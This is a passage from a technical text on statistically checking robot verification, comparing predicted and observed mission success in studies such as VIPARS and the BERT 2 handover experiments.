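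A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% bound from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. The engineer also has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 runs but extends the trial to 473 if there is one failure and to 628 if there are two. A robot that fails 1% of the time would pass this scheme about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

These figures apply only to the conditions of the trial. Thirty flights on calm days do not establish an upper limit on the failure rate in a storm, and three runs through one radiation layout provide less evidence than three runs through different layouts.

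### Adding evidence from simulation and proof

The bounds in the table use only field runs. A proof or a large set of simulations adds evidence, but how much depends on how likely its model is to be wrong.

For example, suppose the model gives a failure rate of 1% and the engineer is 80% confident that the model is right. Clean field runs raise that confidence by an amount that depends on how bad the alternative is:

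| True failure rate if the model is wrong | Confidence in the model after 3 clean runs | After 30 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 99.96% |
| 3% | 81% | 88% |

Thirty runs can expose almost any gross error in the model, although they cannot demonstrate a 1% failure rate by themselves. They are much less likely to reveal a moderate error, such as a failure rate of 3% instead of 1%, which would triple the operator's planned losses. The 80% is also a judgement, which the engineer has to defend with evidence about the model.

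More simulated runs would not raise that figure. A million runs would measure the simulator's failure rate very precisely but would not change the difference between the simulator and the robot. Adding a proof may not help either, because simulation and formal verification both rely on a model of the hardware and physics, as Mitsch and colleagues point out. If both use the same incorrect value for braking power, their agreement does not show that the robot will brake as predicted.

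Testing a proof's assumptions is often easier than testing its conclusion. The braking formula for ground robots assumes a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction delay. An engineer could measure both 50 times in an afternoon on the most slippery floor available, without driving the robot near an obstacle. One measurement outside the assumed limits shows that the proof does not apply on that floor, even if the robot has never hit anything. If all 50 are within the limits, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a measurement falls outside them is still 5.8%, so it also matters how close the worst measurement came to the limits.

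### Missions predicted for a real robot

Damian Lyons of Fordham University, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and their colleagues have compared predictions with the performance of real robots over several years. Their verification tool, VIPARS, uses the robot's mission program and models of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings to compute the probability that the robot will reach its goal within a time limit.

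VIPARS avoids state explosion by representing the robot's position as a *mixture of Gaussians*, a weighted sum of normal distributions, instead of dividing the floor into cells. At each step it shifts the distributions by the commanded movement and widens them to allow for motion noise. If part of a distribution runs into a wall, VIPARS splits the distribution into a part that is stuck at the wall and a part that continues. The weight of the part that arrives is the predicted chance of success.

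In *Verifying Performance for Autonomous Robot Missions with Uncertainty*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues based their noise figures on measurements. They drove a Pioneer 3-AT, a four-wheeled robot, along straight lines of different lengths in a laboratory and recorded how far it ended up from the intended point. They measured turns in a similar way, fitted normal distributions whose spread depends on the distance or angle, and used these to predict complete missions.

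In one early test, the robot drove to two waypoints in succession. Its average end position over ten runs did not differ detectably from the prediction. This test compared only averages, but the risk of hitting a wall also depends on how widely individual runs scatter. Another test addressed collisions directly. The robot had to drive past a box without using its sensors, and VIPARS predicted that its probability of reaching the goal would be below the required 80%. The success rate over 40 runs was only about a third of a standard error from the predicted rate.

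Lyons and colleagues then tried two more realistic missions. In one, the robot drove up a ramp, entered a building through a loading dock, followed a 40-metre hallway and turned into a room. It navigated by dead reckoning, without obstacle avoidance. VIPARS calculated the robot's chances of reaching the five waypoints as 0.91, 0.99, 0.81, 0.99 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.715. In the other mission, the robot had 60 seconds to find a red bucket, standing in for a biological hazard, in a room of about 10 by 12 metres.

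| Mission | Runs | Predicted success | Observed success | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the building and along the hallway | 40 | 72% | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Search for the bucket | 106 | 85% | 83% | 75% to 89% |

These are good results, and few verified predictions have had a comparable test. However, Lyons and colleagues treat finding no statistically significant difference as strong evidence for the prediction, and 40 runs are too few to support that. If the true success rate in the hallway mission had been 62%, ten percentage points below the prediction, their test would have missed the difference slightly more than half the time. Reliably detecting an error of that size would take about 170 runs.

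The hallway result also shows why engineers should compare the causes of failures as well as their totals. VIPARS gave the third waypoint the lowest chance of success, and most real failures happened near it, when the robot got stuck at a corner. But the model for this mission contained no walls, so the predicted failures came only from accumulated position error. In a wider hallway, the real robot would presumably get stuck less often, but the prediction would stay the same.

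### Two robots, and a deadline missed on paper

*Performance Verification for Robot Missions in Uncertain Environments* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to two robots that took turns advancing across a laboratory. One to three rubbish bins stood in their way, in positions that varied between runs. Over 100 trials, the researchers recorded how close each robot came to its goal and how long the mission took. They produced the predictions and measurements separately and compared them only when both were complete, so neither could influence the other.

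They compared whole curves instead of single percentages. One curve gave the probability that both robots would finish within a chosen distance of their goals. VIPARS predicted that this probability would be 0 for distances up to about 0.5 metres and 1 from about 2 metres. Most of the disagreement with the real robots lay between these distances. At about 2 metres, where the predicted probability reached 1, the real robots succeeded 99% of the time. That is close, but a single failure disproves a predicted probability of exactly 1. A prediction of "at least 0.98" would have been easier to defend.

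A second set of tests produced a much larger mismatch. The robot followed waypoints using a localisation program that compares laser readings with a map, and made 50 runs on each of two routes. VIPARS predicted an 18% chance that the robot would finish the first route within 415 seconds, but the real robot did so in 76% of its runs.

A small error in the predicted time can cause an error that large in the probability. For example, if mission times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, 18% of runs meet a 415-second deadline when the average time is slightly above it, and 76% do when the average is slightly below. The two averages differ by only 8 seconds, or 2% of the mission. Lyons and colleagues advise operators to avoid requirements where a small change in the limit greatly changes the probability of success, for example by allowing more time. An operator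 with a fixed deadline can't do that and would need a more accurate model of the robot's speed.

Predictions about collisions can be just as sensitive to small changes. For the second route, VIPARS predicted that the robot would always fail if it relied on wheel measurements without the localisation program. Moving the final waypoints by 15 centimetres changed the prediction to success. The researchers did not run this version on the real robot. A map error of the same size could have reversed the result.

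### When proof, simulation and experiment disagree

The VIPARS studies compare one kind of prediction with one set of measurements. *Corroborative verification* checks the same requirement by proof, simulation and experiment, and treats any disagreement as a sign that a model or a requirement is wrong. Simulation is more realistic than proof but covers fewer cases, and experiment is the most realistic but covers the fewest. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) developed the method for robots that work alongside people.

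They applied it to BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body. The robot and a person assemble a table together, and the robot hands the person a part. It lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, or at least 60% in a weaker version for research use.

| Stage | Method | Successful handovers |
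|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model checking in PRISM, with guessed sensor reliability | Almost 100% |
| 2 | Simulation | 80 of 100 |
| 3 | Real handovers with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| 4 | Simulation after tuning | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| 5 | Model checking after corrections | 88.0% |

The first disagreement arose because the robot sometimes dropped the object before the handover in the simulation, which could not happen in the PRISM model. In a separate test, the real robot dropped the object three times in 100 attempts, so the proof had left out a real failure and the simulation had greatly exaggerated how often it happened.

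In the real handovers, the robot also failed to detect that the person was pulling in seven cases and lost track of the object's position in three. Webster and colleagues put these error rates into the PRISM model, and the result was still almost 100%. The modelled robot kept taking new sensor readings for up to 100 seconds, each with an independent error, so it nearly always got a correct set. But the error rates had been measured per handover, not per reading. As in the earlier doorway example, the model treated persistent errors as independent, so they had little effect on the result.

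With one sensor result per handover, the model gave 0.929 × 0.969 = 0.900. Including a 2% chance of dropping the object reduced this to 0.882, and including a rare software crash found in simulation reduced it further to 0.880.

The final agreement is a fit rather than a successful prediction, because the sensor and grip failure rates came from the same 100 handovers and combining them was bound to give about 88%. Webster and colleagues summarise the three results as 87.9% plus or minus 0.1%, which is far more precise than the experiment allows. With 100 independent handovers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. Results also varied between volunteers, one of whom accounted for four of the twelve failures, and eight of the ten had experience in robotics. A proper test would use the corrected model to predict the results for a new group of people.

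The conclusion about the requirements still holds. Under these conditions, BERT 2 comfortably meets the weaker requirement but almost certainly misses the stricter one, because a robot with a true success rate of 95% would fail 12 or more times in fewer than 1 in 200 sets of 100 attempts.

### Failures that only one method could find

Using several methods also covered events that a single method would have missed. The software crash happened once in 500 simulated handovers. At that rate, 100 real handovers would have an 82% chance of passing without a crash. The experiments never tested what the robot does when the person is not ready, because the volunteers were always ready. The simulation covered this in 53 runs, and the proof covered it completely. But the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, so only the experiments could check the speed limit that applies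 at that distance.

The robot was also supposed to start at restricted speed. It broke this rule in 20 of the 98 real tests that could be assessed, according to the results table, although the paper's text mistakenly gives 78. The simulation showed the same fault in 63 of 500 runs. The PRISM model contained no speeds, so a team relying on the proof alone would have missed the fault.

Another disagreement came from the definition of a failure. The robot was required to hand over the object if the person was ready. The simulated robot did so in all 446 relevant runs, and the real one in 88 of 98. The simulation's checking software had defined "ready" as "the sensors indicate that the person is ready", so it did not count sensor errors as failures.

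Building three models of one task takes more work than building one, but starting with the easier methods helps a team decide which experiments to run. Engineers may also stop looking for errors once the overall success rates agree. If the first simulation had dropped the object in 12% of runs, it would have matched the real success rate of 88% for the wrong reason. Comparing each type of failure separately guards against this. After tuning, the simulated robot missed the person's pull in 6.5% of handovers, compared with 7.1% in reality, and lost track of the object in 4.2%, compared with 3.1%.

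### What was real in each case study

Some field trials keep more of the original problem than others. The table compares the studies in this section with four from earlier sections.

| Case study | Real | Simulated or replaced | Runs | Prediction and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway mission | Robot, building | Nothing | 40 | 72% predicted, 70% observed |
| Bucket search | Robot, camera, room | Biological hazard | 106 | 85% predicted, 83% observed |
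| Two robots among bins | Robots, obstacles | Biological hazard | 100 | Close, except at intermediate distances |
| Map-based navigation | Robot, rooms | Nothing | 50 on each of two routes | 18% predicted, 76% observed for one deadline |
| BERT 2 handover | Robot, volunteers | Assembly work around the handover | 100 | Almost 100% predicted, 88% observed |
| Corsham mine | Robot, mine | Radiation | 3 | 99% required per decision, no violations |
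| Loch Ness | Vehicle, loch | Nothing in the water | 1 per method | 7,939 points in tuned simulation, 8,860 in the loch |
| STRANDS robots | Robots, buildings, people | Nothing | 43 in four deployments | No comparison of predicted and actual success |
| Drone in turbulence | Nothing | Drone, obstacles, gusts | 10,000 per policy | Success never below the computed bound |

The study with the most runs used no real robot. The longest operation among people has not been compared with its planner's predictions, although the STRANDS logs might still allow that comparison.

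### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

A wrong noise model is the easiest cause to detect because it also affects successful runs. If a robot drifts further per metre than the model allows, a few dozen measurements will show it before a collision happens. Noise figures from one place often don't apply in another. The Pioneer's came from an indoor floor and would not apply on gravel. Xu and colleagues note that models of how water acts on a vehicle depend strongly on its shape, how it is operating and its surroundings, so they transfer poorly to other vehicles and sites. The turbulence simulations used one wind model throughout, so they could not reveal an error in that model.

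Missing states are harder to find because measuring the modelled quantities doesn't reveal them. They show up in the log as events that the model doesn't include, such as BERT 2 dropping the object or a decorator switching off a STRANDS robot. Adding the missing state fixes the model only for that event. An engineer can look for others by asking people who operate similar robots and by running a realistic simulator hundreds of times, which revealed the crash in BERT 2's software.

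Tuning a simulator to match a field trial, as at Loch Ness, can hide a gap between its predictions and the robot's real behaviour. Tuning is still useful if the engineer keeps some runs back for testing. With 100 runs, for instance, the engineer could tune the simulator on 60 and compare its predictions with the other 40, preferably from different days or with different people. The comparison would be less precise with fewer runs, but it could reveal errors that tuning on all 100 would hide.

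When software simulates the hazard, as with the radiation at Corsham, the trial cannot show how the hazard affects the robot's sensors and electronics. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* gives the example of radiation that gradually degrades a sensor, which engineers can imitate in software if they know how the sensor degrades. The paper advises teams to record which aspects of the real environment a laboratory test reproduces well, which it reproduces less realistically, and which it leaves out. For Corsham, the record would list the real mine floors and passages as reproduced well, the radiation, simulated without shielding, as less realistic, and radiation damage as left out.

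The robot's software can also differ from the model of it. For their first map-based route, Lyons and colleagues tried two ways of representing the localisation program. One was a simple formula in which the position estimate improves steadily with time. The other ran the actual program during verification, and its predictions were closer to the real robot's performance. Running the actual program takes longer, and each call gives the result for only one position, so VIPARS has to combine the results of many calls. An engineer can test for such differences by feeding the same recorded sensor data to the model and the robot's software and comparing the resulting actions.

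### Learning from accidents

Accident reports can reveal states missing from a model, but they rarely show whether a predicted failure rate was right. The Amazon drone's collision with power lines in suburban Detroit is evidence that the model should include cables. To estimate a crash rate, an analyst would also need the number of flights and how many of them passed near cables.

A single loss is weak evidence about the probability of loss per mission, even when the number of missions is known. The underwater vehicle Ran disappeared under the Dotson Ice Shelf after more than 40 missions under ice. If an engineer had predicted a 2% chance of loss per mission, the chance of losing Ran within 41 missions would have been 56%, so the loss would not have contradicted the prediction. A predicted chance of 1 in 10,000 would be much harder to defend, because it implies only a 0.4% chance of a loss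 within 41 missions.

The cause of such a loss may be impossible to trace, since any record stored on board is lost with the vehicle. To preserve some evidence from future losses, an operator could have the vehicle send out log data during the mission, for example as short summaries to acoustic nodes whenever it passes within range. At a few hundred bits per second, a node could receive the vehicle's position, battery level and latest fault codes in a few seconds.
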